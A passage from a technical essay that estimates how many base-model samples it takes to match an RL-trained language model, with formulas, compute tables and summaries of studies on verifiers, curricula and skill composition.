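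A deflationist can instead keep the external verifier and attribute the capability to the model and verifier together. This is reasonable for a programmer who always has a complete set of tests, since training then mostly reduces the search they need to do. But it does not show that training added nothing to the model, because without tests the trained model solves the problem nine times in ten, while the base model fails almost every time.

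## How much base-model sampling it takes to match a trained model

For a programmer who has a complete set of tests, the value of training depends on how much search it replaces. For a base model with success probability p, the matching budget is the number of attempts k at which pass@k equals q, the trained model's success rate in a single attempt. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^k = q for k gives

k = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

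When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so for q = 0.9 the matching budget is about 2.3/p. In the running example, the base model needs about 2.3 million attempts to match one attempt by the trained model.

The number of attempts needed depends much more on p than on q. When p is one in a million, matching a trained model that succeeds half the time takes about 690,000 attempts, and matching one that succeeds 99 percent of the time takes 4.6 million. Making p ten times smaller multiplies the number of attempts by ten.

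If the trained model gets m attempts at a problem, they all fail with probability (1 − q)^m. The base model needs m × k attempts to do equally well, so the ratio of base attempts to trained attempts on a single problem is k, whatever the value of m.

### From attempts to computation

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it writes, ignoring the extra work of relating the token to earlier text. Researchers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a model with 7 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens, one attempt costs about

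2 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^4 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

The table shows the compute and time needed to reach a 90 percent chance of success. The times assume a processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The last column gives the number of tasks after which a training run of 10^21 FLOP takes less compute than sampling.

| Base success probability | Attempts | FLOP per task | Time on one processor | Tasks to break even |
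|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 230 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 80 seconds | 31,000 |
| 10^−3 | 2,300 | 3.2 × 10^17 | 13 minutes | 3,100 |
| 10^−6 | 2.3 million | 3.2 × 10^20 | 9 days | 4 |
| 10^−12 | 2.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^26 | 25,500 years | 1 |

The research organization Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, the largest published estimate for any training run as of September 2025. If a 7-billion-parameter model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of solving a task with each sample, sampling enough to expect one solution would use nearly two thirds as much compute on that task alone.

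### When training pays for itself

If the base model needs k attempts to match one attempt by the trained model, training saves k − 1 attempts per task. When training takes C FLOP and each attempt takes c FLOP, those savings equal the training compute after C / ((k − 1)c) tasks. The base model could make about 7.1 million attempts with 10^21 FLOP. At 2.3 million attempts per task, that compute would run out during the fourth task.

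These figures assume that the base model always makes the full number of attempts. A program that checks each attempt and stops at the first success makes only q/p attempts on average, or 900,000 in the running example. This raises the break-even point from 4 tasks to 8, and from 3,100 to about 7,900 when p is one in a thousand. At that higher success rate, someone with a few hundred tasks and a good set of tests would do better to sample than to train.

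*ML-Agent* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation for a 7-billion-parameter model trained to do machine-learning engineering. Preparing it cost $322.81, including $29.14 for reinforcement learning, and most of the rest went on collecting demonstrations. The trained agent typically recovered the full cost within a few thousand runs. The paper compared the trained agent with one that relied on elaborate prompting, so the result does not measure how much base-model sampling the training replaced.

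The calculation counts only tasks that training makes reliable. It also requires that failed attempts do no harm and that the user can try again.

### What experiments can measure

Researchers can rarely measure p directly when it is very small. By the rule of three, if all n attempts fail, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For q = 0.9, the matching budget is then at least about 0.77n. After 8,192 failures, for example, a researcher can conclude that the budget is at least about 6,300 attempts. Evidence for a budget in the millions therefore requires either millions of attempts or extrapolation.

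Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, stayed within a range that they could sample. They gave RLVR models 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts per problem and looked for the number of attempts that brought the base model to the same pass@k. The trained models used their default sampling settings, while the group chose settings for the base models from a large pool. The fitted rule was a power law:

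N_base ≈ α × N_trained^β

On MATH500, β was 0.6, and α ranged from 2.3 to 7.0 across seven models. For Qwen2.5-7B, α was 2.64, so the base model needed about 2.6 attempts to match one attempt by the trained model, and about 14 to match 16. The two models need the same number of attempts at about 11, and beyond that the base model needs fewer. Yue and colleagues found that this crossing came at tens or hundreds of attempts, but they did not choose separate settings for the base model.

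On any single problem, β would be 1 because the exchange rate is constant. The exponent of 0.6 therefore reflects the mix of problems in the benchmark. The trained model solves many of them on its first attempt, and further attempts may add little on the rest.

The rule predicted the trained Qwen2.5-7B's scores to within 3.4 percentage points on average across four benchmarks, but a simpler baseline did about as well. The rule fitted poorly for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model with the highest α, with an average error of 13.9 points on MATH500. On AIME, the best fit had β = 0, which implies that a fixed number of base attempts matches any number of trained ones. Sun and colleagues had only 60 AIME problems and could not distinguish this fit from β = 0.6. When they extended the test to 64 attempts, and to 256 on AIME, the average error rose to 5.0 points overall and 12.5 on AIME. They limit their conclusions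 to the training methods and budgets they tested.

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger number. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs that draw a described picture, using rewards from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They compared the best SigLIP score among N drawings at different stages of training.

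Later versions of the model had higher scores, but their lead shrank as N grew. Chen and colleagues fitted straight lines to the differences and extended them until they reached zero, at between 10^6 and 10^8 samples. They concluded that training had achieved something that simple sampling could not practically achieve.

The starting point was the model after 30 steps of reinforcement learning, so the result does not describe the untrained model. A straight-line fit may also be inaccurate far beyond the data. Training directly optimized the SigLIP score, so the result may not apply to other measures of quality. But training also raised the average score from 0.325 to 0.596 on a separate test made up of questions about the drawings.

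The crossing, where both models do equally well with the same number of attempts, is also higher than the matching budget. The base model needs fewer attempts to match a single drawing by the trained model, because the trained model's best drawing out of a million scores higher than its typical one. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the power law gives about 11 attempts for the crossing and 2.6 for the matching budget. The range of 10^6 to 10^8 therefore overstates how many base-model attempts would match one trained attempt, even if the extrapolation is correct.

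### How averages hide the hard cases

The exchange rate can be small across a benchmark but very large on some of its problems. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found this pattern in image generation. The study used 398 new prompts to compare Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with a version trained by reinforcement learning. With a perfect way to pick out correct images, about 7.5 images from the base model matched one from the trained model on average.

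The overall figure of 7.5 doesn't describe all prompts well, because the number of base images needed depended on whether the prompt specified where objects should be. About four were enough to match one trained image when it did not, but even 32 were too few when it did, as in a request for one object to the left of another. When people looked through eight base images for each prompt that specified positions, they found a correct one for 52 percent of the prompts, while a single trained image was correct for 92 percent.

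Bhatnagar also counted the prompts that only one model solved in 128 attempts. The trained model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved 3. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20.

Putting an average p into the matching-budget formula can make the answer wrong by a factor of many thousands. Suppose the base model has a 0.2 probability of solving each problem in half of a benchmark on each attempt, and a one-in-a-million probability for each problem in the other half. The average is about 0.1, so the formula gives 22 attempts. But after 22 attempts, the base model would have solved only about half of the problems, and reaching 90 percent would take about 1.6 million attempts.

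Bay and Yearick (2026) prove the general result in *When More Sampling Hurts*. For a given average success probability, the share of problems solved in n attempts is highest when all problems are equally hard. Any spread in difficulty lowers it, so the formula gives the smallest budget that could be enough.

They also work out the case in which success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If a and b are its parameters, the average is a/(a + b), and for large n the share of problems still unsolved is about

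Γ(a + b)/Γ(b) × n^(−a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With a = 0.2 and b = 1.8, the average is again 0.1, but solving 90 percent of the problems takes about 140,000 attempts. Each halving of the unsolved share takes 32 times as many attempts. A study that reports only an average exchange rate cannot show whether training produced many small improvements or a few jumps like the one in the running example.

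### Choosing an answer without a verifier

The matching budget counts a problem as solved once a correct answer appears among the attempts. Without a verifier, a user still has to find it. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures the difference on 512 GSM8K questions, with 32 attempts at each by a small base model:

| Way of choosing among 32 attempts | Correct |
|---|---|
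| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Check of the format only | 21.3% |
| No choice, a single attempt | 20.9% |

More attempts do not necessarily close the gap. Bay and Yearick point out that a vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and never repeats any other answer. A vote among 100 attempts is right about 11 percent of the time, and a vote among 1,000 almost never is, even though the chance that the right answer appears at least once approaches 100 percent.

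A trained selector can recover part of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), one recovered 29 percent of that gap on one set of hard problems, but only 13 percent on another. With a larger model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

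Bhatnagar found that practical selection falls short for images too. When a vision-language model chose one of 16 images from the base model, its choice was 9.3 points less accurate than a single image from the trained model, counting an image as correct only if two automatic judges both approved it. Human judges found a gap of 5.5 points in one check and 6.5 in another. The automatic judge that resembled the training reward overstated the gap, and the one that resembled the selector showed no gap. The number of base-model samples needed to match a trained model can therefore depend on who judges the result.

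*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the chance of producing a good answer from the ability to recognize one. If a model proposes good and bad candidates equally often, drawing more samples doesn't show which are good. Picking out the good ones requires other evidence, such as the results of running a program, a proof check or the judgment of a reviewer with relevant knowledge.

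Imperfect tests also limit what sampling can achieve. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work on programming showing that unit tests which accept wrong programs put a ceiling on the accuracy of repeated sampling. Let f be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and suppose that it accepts every correct one. If a program returns the first accepted attempt, the chance that it is correct is

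p / (p + (1 − p)f)

In the running example, if the tests wrongly accept one faulty program in a thousand, they will accept about a thousand faulty programs for each correct one, and the returned program will be correct only 0.1 percent of the time. For it to be correct nine times in ten, f would have to be at most about one in 9 million. The verifier has to raise the odds of a correct program by the same factor of 9 million that separates the base model from the trained one. Reinforcement learning with the same tests would be no better, because it would also reward about a thousand wrong programs for each correct one.

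### Correlated failures and better search

Attempts at a single problem are independent if the software draws fresh random tokens for each one and keeps the prompt and settings fixed. Many attempts may repeat the same mistake, but p already accounts for this. Bay and Yearick measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it close to zero. The strong correlation in pooled benchmark results comes mostly from some problems being harder than others.

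This correlation limits how precisely repeated attempts can measure a benchmark average. If ρ is the correlation between attempts, n attempts at a problem provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, a thousand attempts provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The limit does not apply to search, because the thousandth attempt may be the first to solve a particular problem.

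Attempts can fail together if they share something that software sampled only once, such as a plan. Suppose every attempt follows the same plan, and one plan in five cannot work. Then no number of attempts would raise the chance of success above 80 percent, so none would match a trained model with q = 0.9. To match it, the search would have to sample new plans as well as new attempts.

Smarter search, such as checking each step or power sampling, can also reduce the number of attempts the base model needs. The matching budget therefore applies only to independent sampling, and the base model could succeed with a smaller one.

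Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, had one model suggest ideas for solving a mathematics problem and another write solutions based on them. They tested a 32-billion-parameter model on 178 problems it had failed to solve in 100 earlier attempts. Ideas from an untrained 7-billion-parameter model raised the larger model's pass@50 from 11.8 to 20.6 percent without changing its weights.

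The group then used reinforcement learning to improve the smaller model's suggestions. On 1,000 other hard problems, the larger model's pass@128 rose from 19.0 percent with ordinary sampling to 39.2 percent with the trained suggestions. Ordinary sampling would need at least 2.4 times as many attempts to reach 39.2 percent, and more if the problems differ in difficulty. But the smaller model had been trained to make these suggestions, so the result doesn't show what the two untrained models could do.

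Poorly chosen sampling settings can make a base model appear to need more samples to match a trained model than it does. Labiad and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which suggested ideas had appeared to help on MATH500. The original settings had kept the answers unusually similar, and the benefit largely disappeared with more varied sampling.

The number of attempts can also be a poor measure of how much computation a search uses. Sun and colleagues ran 24 ordinary sampling settings on the base model in about 4.6 GPU-hours. Eight runs of more elaborate search took about 452 GPU-hours, because a single result could require many partial or complete answers. Comparisons between different kinds of search should therefore be based on computation.

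### Compute-equivalent gain

Another graded measure, the compute-equivalent gain, compares the effect of training with that of using a larger model instead of making more attempts (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score after an improvement such as fine-tuning, and a model without the improvement would need C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

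Davidson and colleagues estimated this from published results rather than their own experiments. Most of the methods they examined had gains above 5 on at least some benchmarks, and some had gains above 20. The one-time compute for a method was typically less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The measure also applies to search. Using a trained verifier to choose among 100 answers gave a gain of more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark, but took about 200 times as much compute per answer.

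Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies the measure to models trained to reason at length before answering. It fits a curve relating training computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then uses the curve to estimate how much computation would be needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On a set of difficult science questions, the gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Across several OpenAI and Anthropic models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

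These figures combine the effects of training with those of longer answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers, assuming that the newer model is the older one with reasoning training added. Exchange rates counted in attempts also don't account for answer length. If one attempt by the trained model replaces 2.6 by the base model but is three times as long, it saves no computation.

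Compute-equivalent gain avoids a yes-or-no threshold and can be calculated even if the base model's success rate on some problems is too low to measure. But it depends on the choice of tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early model fine-tuned on human feedback, had a gain of more than a factor of 3,900 for following instructions, but they found no gain on many other language tasks. The gain can also depend on model size. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* distinguishes algorithms that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on the amount of compute used.

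To apply the measure to the running example, researchers would need to know how success on that one programming problem improves with more pretraining. If ten times the computation multiplied the odds of success by 100, the rise in the success rate from one in a million to nine in ten would be a gain of about 3,000. If it multiplied the odds by 1,000, the same rise would be a gain of about 200. Very large gains may correspond to models that nobody could build, because there may not be enough text to pretrain them.

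The measure is most useful for comparing the size of improvements across a group of tasks. It cannot settle whether an improvement counts as a new capability, because the same question arises for a model pretrained with ten times the computation. That model's success rates may have risen a little on many tasks, or from almost zero to nearly one on a few.

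## How training reaches solutions that sampling would not find

Suppose a developer includes the programming problem from the running example in a training set, and the model attempts it 1,600 times during training. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the tests, the chance that at least one passes is 0.16 percent, so there would almost always be no success on this problem for reinforcement learning to reinforce. If training still raises the success rate to nine in ten, the model has almost certainly learned from something other than its own successes on that problem.

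### When every attempt fails

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all fail. Every reward is 0, so the group's average and each answer's score are also 0. The problem then adds nothing to the update, apart from any penalty for moving away from the base model.

A single success would change this. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a score of √7, or about 2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.38. This pushes the model strongly toward the correct answer, but if each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being correct, the model would need 125,000 groups on average to produce one.

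The chances improve if the training set contains many problems of this kind. With 1,000 of them and 1,600 attempts at each, there is about an 80 percent chance of at least one success overall. But that success helps with the other 999 problems only if what the model learns from it also applies to them.

A reward that is nearly always 0 also carries very little information. The average information in one pass-or-fail result, in bits, is

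H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. In the running example, each attempt provides 0.00002 bits, as given earlier, so all 1,600 attempts together would provide about 0.03 bits.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares this with pretraining, where each token provides about 3 bits for most of the run. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or a fail gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, and in the running example it would get about two billionths of a bit. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and the post notes that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a solution works matters more for a task than the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board.

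Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, draw a stronger conclusion from a theorem by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025). It concerns training with the KL penalty described earlier, and π* is again the optimum. The theorem uses a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which any answer's probability has to grow:

C_cov = max π*(y | x) / P₀(y | x)

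To get close to the optimum, a training method needs a number of samples at least on the order of

min { C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward. In the running example, C_cov is 900,000 and exp(1/β) is about 9 million. The bound is therefore about 900,000 samples, ignoring constants, which is close to the million attempts that the first success takes on average.

Yuan and Xie infer from a lower bound on sample count that discovering truly novel solutions by reinforcement learning is computationally intractable when the base model rarely produces them. The bound describes the worst case. Every method needs at least that many samples on some problems in a class, even with a simple family of models, but other problems in the class may need fewer. A problem can be much easier if the model can learn parts of its solution elsewhere.

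### Small improvements that multiply

Many hard tasks are chains of steps. If a task has M steps that each succeed independently with probability s, the model completes the task with probability s^M. Wang and colleagues call this the multiplicative barrier. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time completes a five-step task with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. If training raises the step rate to 70 percent, that probability rises to 0.7^5, or about 0.168, which moves the task from their null set to their feasible set.

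Small differences in reliability matter even more in longer chains:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.000001 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.0008 | 3 × 10^−16 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The program described earlier, which depends on 20 choices with even odds, passes about once in a million attempts. If training raised the success rate of each choice from 50 to 99.5 percent, the program would pass about nine times in ten. The model would not have to complete this program during training, provided that the same kinds of choice came up in shorter problems. Before training, it would solve a problem with three such choices one time in eight, so eight attempts would include at least one success 66 percent of the time.

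Wang and colleagues tested this idea with Algebrarium, a program that generates problems in artificial algebraic systems. In one system, each element is a move forward or backward on a line, with the distance written in base 7 using the letters a to g for the digits 0 to 6. Combining FWD(ad) with BACK(ef) means adding 3 and −33, which gives −30, or BACK(ec). The other three systems imitate the rotors of an Enigma machine, knitting instructions that can cancel each other, and the turns of a Rubik's cube.

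The group trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on 3,200 single-operation problems from each system. The 800 test problems each required two to five operations. After training, 22.6 percent of the null-set tasks became feasible, and the average success rate on these was about 60 percent, although the models had never received a reward for combining operations.

Some of the gain may come from learning the notation or the required answer format, rather than from better arithmetic. The models earned almost no reward at the start of training, even on single operations, so they may have had to learn one of these first. Learning either would help on every test problem.

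Multiplying success rates across steps also magnifies losses. The Llama and Gemma models became worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen lost less. A drop from 99 to 90 percent on one kind of step would lower the success rate of a task with 20 such steps from 82 to 12 percent.

### Do steps succeed independently?

The chance of completing a chain is always the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The formula s^M adds the assumption that these chances are the same as when the model attempts each step on its own, but they can be higher or lower.

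Suppose a model applies a rule correctly at every step in 30 percent of its attempts and gets every step wrong in the rest. Its success rate is then 30 percent both on each step and on a five-step task. If training raised the share of correct attempts to 70 percent, the task's success rate would rise from 30 to 70 percent, not leap from near zero. A model that corrects its mistakes would also have a higher task success rate than the product of its step success rates.

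A chain of steps can also be harder than the steps on their own, because the model has to decide which step comes next and keep track of earlier results. In that case, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps overestimates how often the model completes the whole chain.

Wang and colleagues checked the assumption by giving the models each step separately, with the previous step's correct result. They multiplied the success rates on the steps and compared the product with the success rate on the complete problem. The correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.96, and accuracy fell with the number of operations roughly as the formula predicts.

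A high correlation does not show that the formula gives the right success rate, because the correlation would be perfect even if the true rate were always half of the product. Some of the untrained Llama and Gemma models also scored close to zero on both measures, which leaves little to compare. The results support the more modest claim that making steps more reliable can raise success on long tasks by much more than it raises success on the steps.

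### Learning from easier problems

A developer can use this effect by ordering the training problems from easy to hard. Suppose the model starts with a 50 percent chance of getting each choice right, so it would pass the 20-choice program about once in a million attempts. It first trains on three-choice problems, which it already solves about one time in eight, until it gets each choice right 90 percent of the time. It then passes the 20-choice program 12 percent of the time, so a group of eight attempts includes a success 65 percent of the time. Training can now reward complete solutions and raise the success rate of each choice to 99.5 percent.

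Mixing easy and hard problems does not guarantee this kind of progress. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics questions and grouped the questions by how often the base model had solved them in 256 attempts. The success rate rose by 36.6 percentage points on training questions the base model had solved 65 to 128 times, but by only 0.5 points on those it had never solved. On the test set, the trained model failed all 256 attempts at 16.7 percent of the questions the base model had solved one to four times.

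Kim and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO combines questions in one update. A hard question whose eight answers are all wrong adds nothing to the update, so the easier questions determine its direction. If the hard and easy questions need different methods, the update can make a correct answer to the hard question even less likely. Learning from easier questions therefore helps most when the hard questions require the same steps.

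Cai and colleagues tried to get a model to solve harder problems by adding outside help. They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by when the first success came. They fine-tuned it on solutions, written with a stronger model's help, to 10 problems that it had solved only after many attempts and 10 that it had never solved. They then trained it with GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include enough successes. They repeated the procedure three times, measuring again at the start of each round.

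The group did this with five models and tested them on MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each pairing of a model with a problem as one case, the starting models left 538 cases unsolved, and the trained models solved 226 of them. The trained models also failed in 38 cases that the starting models had solved.

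Several details weaken the result as evidence about reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions added information from outside the model, and the main comparison does not separate their effect from the effect of the training order. Ordinary RLVR also beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks for Qwen3-8B.

Some of the baseline figures are also puzzling. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as a judge, solved only 15.2 percent of MATH500 in one attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 49.8 percent. If a short answer limit or a strict format caused the low scores, part of the gain could come from learning to finish answers or format them correctly. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the reported benchmark scores imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the reported count is 86. Excluding that model leaves 452 unsolved cases, of which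 173 became solvable.

### Building procedures from known steps

Composition experiments try to separate knowing the parts of a solution from being able to combine them. Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes an influential experiment from *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), by Lifan Yuan and colleagues. Yuan's team first taught a model individual functions, such as f and g, without showing it f(g(x)). They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to combine the functions, and the skill transferred to new settings.

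Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) question how much this experiment shows about whether reinforcement learning can create new capabilities. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they point out that the experiment began with a large pretrained model, which may already have learned general patterns for combining functions. Reinforcement learning might then have amplified one of those patterns.

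Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an invented system of rewriting rules. The system has 20 letters, and each can expand into one to three longer strings. If b expands to dff, the model can also contract dff back to b. They pretrained the model on random sequences of single expansions and contractions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce a long string to one target letter within 256 tokens.

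At difficulty 1, a solution made only of single contractions fits within the limit. Each higher level requires one more contraction than the level before, so from difficulty 2 upward the model has to find a shorter route. The training problems covered difficulties 1 to 3, and the tests covered 1 to 5. The table shows what percentage of the 16 problems at each level the pretrained model solved.

| Difficulty | 64 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
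|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The base model had failed in all 32,768 attempts at these two levels, so with 95 percent confidence its average success probability on them was below about one in 11,000.

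Because the rules are known, the group could check every rewrite and see how the model had changed. Early in training, it mainly became better at single contractions. It then began to merge several contractions into one step. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, the model could go directly from bae to a. These merged steps became more common than single contractions after about 12,500 training iterations, and by the end the model was mostly reusing merged steps it had found earlier.

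The reward checked only the format and the final letter, so the model could also have passed by inventing illegal rewrites. A second method, which fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, did produce many of these. It copied everything in a successful attempt, including illegal steps. GRPO also uses the failures. Suppose n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of rewrite appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. The update then favors that rewrite only if

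k₊/n − k₋/(G − n) > 0

An illegal rewrite that is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones therefore becomes less likely, even if it sometimes appears in an attempt that passes. The model trained with GRPO ended up making far fewer illegal rewrites and kept improving after the other model levelled off.

The difficulty in this experiment comes entirely from the length limit. The pretrained model might solve more of the problems if it could write out every contraction, so the result concerns what it can do in 256 tokens. Someone who cares only about the final answer could reasonably say that the trained model had become more concise. But people also merge steps to make long calculations manageable, and pretraining had included no examples of merging.

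The group ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B with logical circuits. They gave the logical operations meaningless names and taught the model to remove one operation at a time. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at four levels that required shortcuts, with 40 circuits per level and 16 attempts per circuit. The starting model had rarely solved any of these, even with 1,024 attempts. Every success used at least one valid shortcut.

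One shortcut replaces "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, because "Y xor Y" is always false. Training had never required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly in 7 of the 9 circuits where it was useful. Another shortcut, which has a different structure, replaces "(X and Y) or X" with X. The model did not use it in any of 11 circuits. So the model could apply its new skill beyond memorized strings, but only to similar cases.

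Changing what the model sees can also help a lesson carry over. Yuan and Xie note that a model normally chooses its next move from the full history of earlier moves, so it may treat the same position as new each time it reaches it by a different route. They gave Qwen3-4B only the current state of a puzzle. With the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, its success rate on Sokoban, a box-pushing game, was 76.1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent with the full history. On the number puzzle Futoshiki, it was 75.0 percent, compared with 0.2 percent. These puzzles have a clearly defined state, and Yuan and Xie trained a separate model to track it, so the method may be harder to apply to an open-ended proof. Still, the near-zero scores with the full history were evidently not the limit of what reinforcement learning could teach that base model.

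### Agents that search for information

Zhai and colleagues looked for a similar effect in models that use a search tool. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 HotpotQA questions and fine-tuned another on expert examples for the same questions. Half of the questions compare two things, and half require one search to find out what to search for next. The table shows how many of 100 test questions of each type a model solved at least once in 64 attempts. Models could search up to five times per attempt, except in mathematics, where they had no search tool.

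| Questions | Starting model | Fine-tuned on examples | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Comparison, separate searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two-step, dependent searches | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the two-step questions, the GRPO model did slightly worse than the starting model with one attempt, scoring 33.5 percent against 36.3 percent. It overtook the starting model at about four attempts and was 4 percentage points ahead at 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the reverse crossing. Zhai and colleagues interpret their result as an expansion of what the model can do.

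The evidence for that expansion is weak. The GRPO model solved five two-step questions that the starting model had missed and missed one that the starting model had solved. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. The difference between the two training methods is better supported. The GRPO model solved nine questions that the fine-tuned model missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned model solved. Under the same assumption, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2 percent of the time.

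In 64 attempts at each two-step question, the GRPO model used about 45 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the starting model and 15 for the fine-tuned one. The starting model assigned higher probability to the GRPO model's search queries than to its reasoning about the results. These findings are the basis for the group's view that training reweighted existing strategies.

Reweighting can increase the number of questions solved when the number of attempts is limited. A question with a success probability of 0.001 per attempt has a 6 percent chance of being solved within 64 attempts. If reweighting raises that probability to 0.05, the chance becomes 96 percent.

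### Models that know every part and still fail

Qu tested whether mastering the parts is enough, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and an attempt passed only if every intermediate string was correct.

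Qu gave copies of three small models different supervised training and then applied the same GRPO procedure to each. Some copies were also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations. The table gives the percentage of 150 test problems solved in one attempt before and after GRPO. The figures after GRPO are averages over three runs.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
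|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
| F and G, 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |
| F only, 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |

The models that had learned both F and G performed each one almost perfectly, but each model failed in all 9,600 attempts at the test problems. If their steps had succeeded independently, the models would have solved nearly every problem. GRPO improved only Gemma.

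Gemma's training logs explain the exception. Before GRPO, Gemma solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. This success rate, about one in 20,000 attempts, was enough for training to start. At that rate, 9,600 attempts at the test problems would produce no successes about 64 percent of the time, so no one could have predicted from Gemma's score of zero on the test that it would learn.

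After 300 examples, the models that saw G only inside combinations still failed almost every time when asked to perform G alone. But they sometimes used it correctly in a longer problem, and GRPO training made them do so more often. In this experiment, the best predictor of improvement was whether the model ever completed a whole solution during training. Qu acknowledges that the results do not show that measuring the separate skills improves the prediction.

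This seems to conflict with the Algebrarium results, where training on single operations was enough. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues used larger general-purpose models that could write long answers and could probably already work through an expression step by step. Qu's small models may have learned to perform one operation and stop.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied pretraining. Models that had often seen several contractions in a row later learned to merge them, while a model that had seen about as many contractions, but fewer in a row, mostly did not. Knowing the individual steps helped much less without some experience of doing them in sequence.

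### Does reweighting imply a ceiling?

In the example of the 20-choice program, training raises the success rate of each choice from 50 to 99.5 percent. This is amplification, because the base model already got each choice right half the time. But the success rate for the whole program rises from one in a million to nine in ten, which most of the thresholds discussed earlier would count as a new capability. The same training run can therefore amplify the model's ability to do each step while creating the ability to do the whole task.

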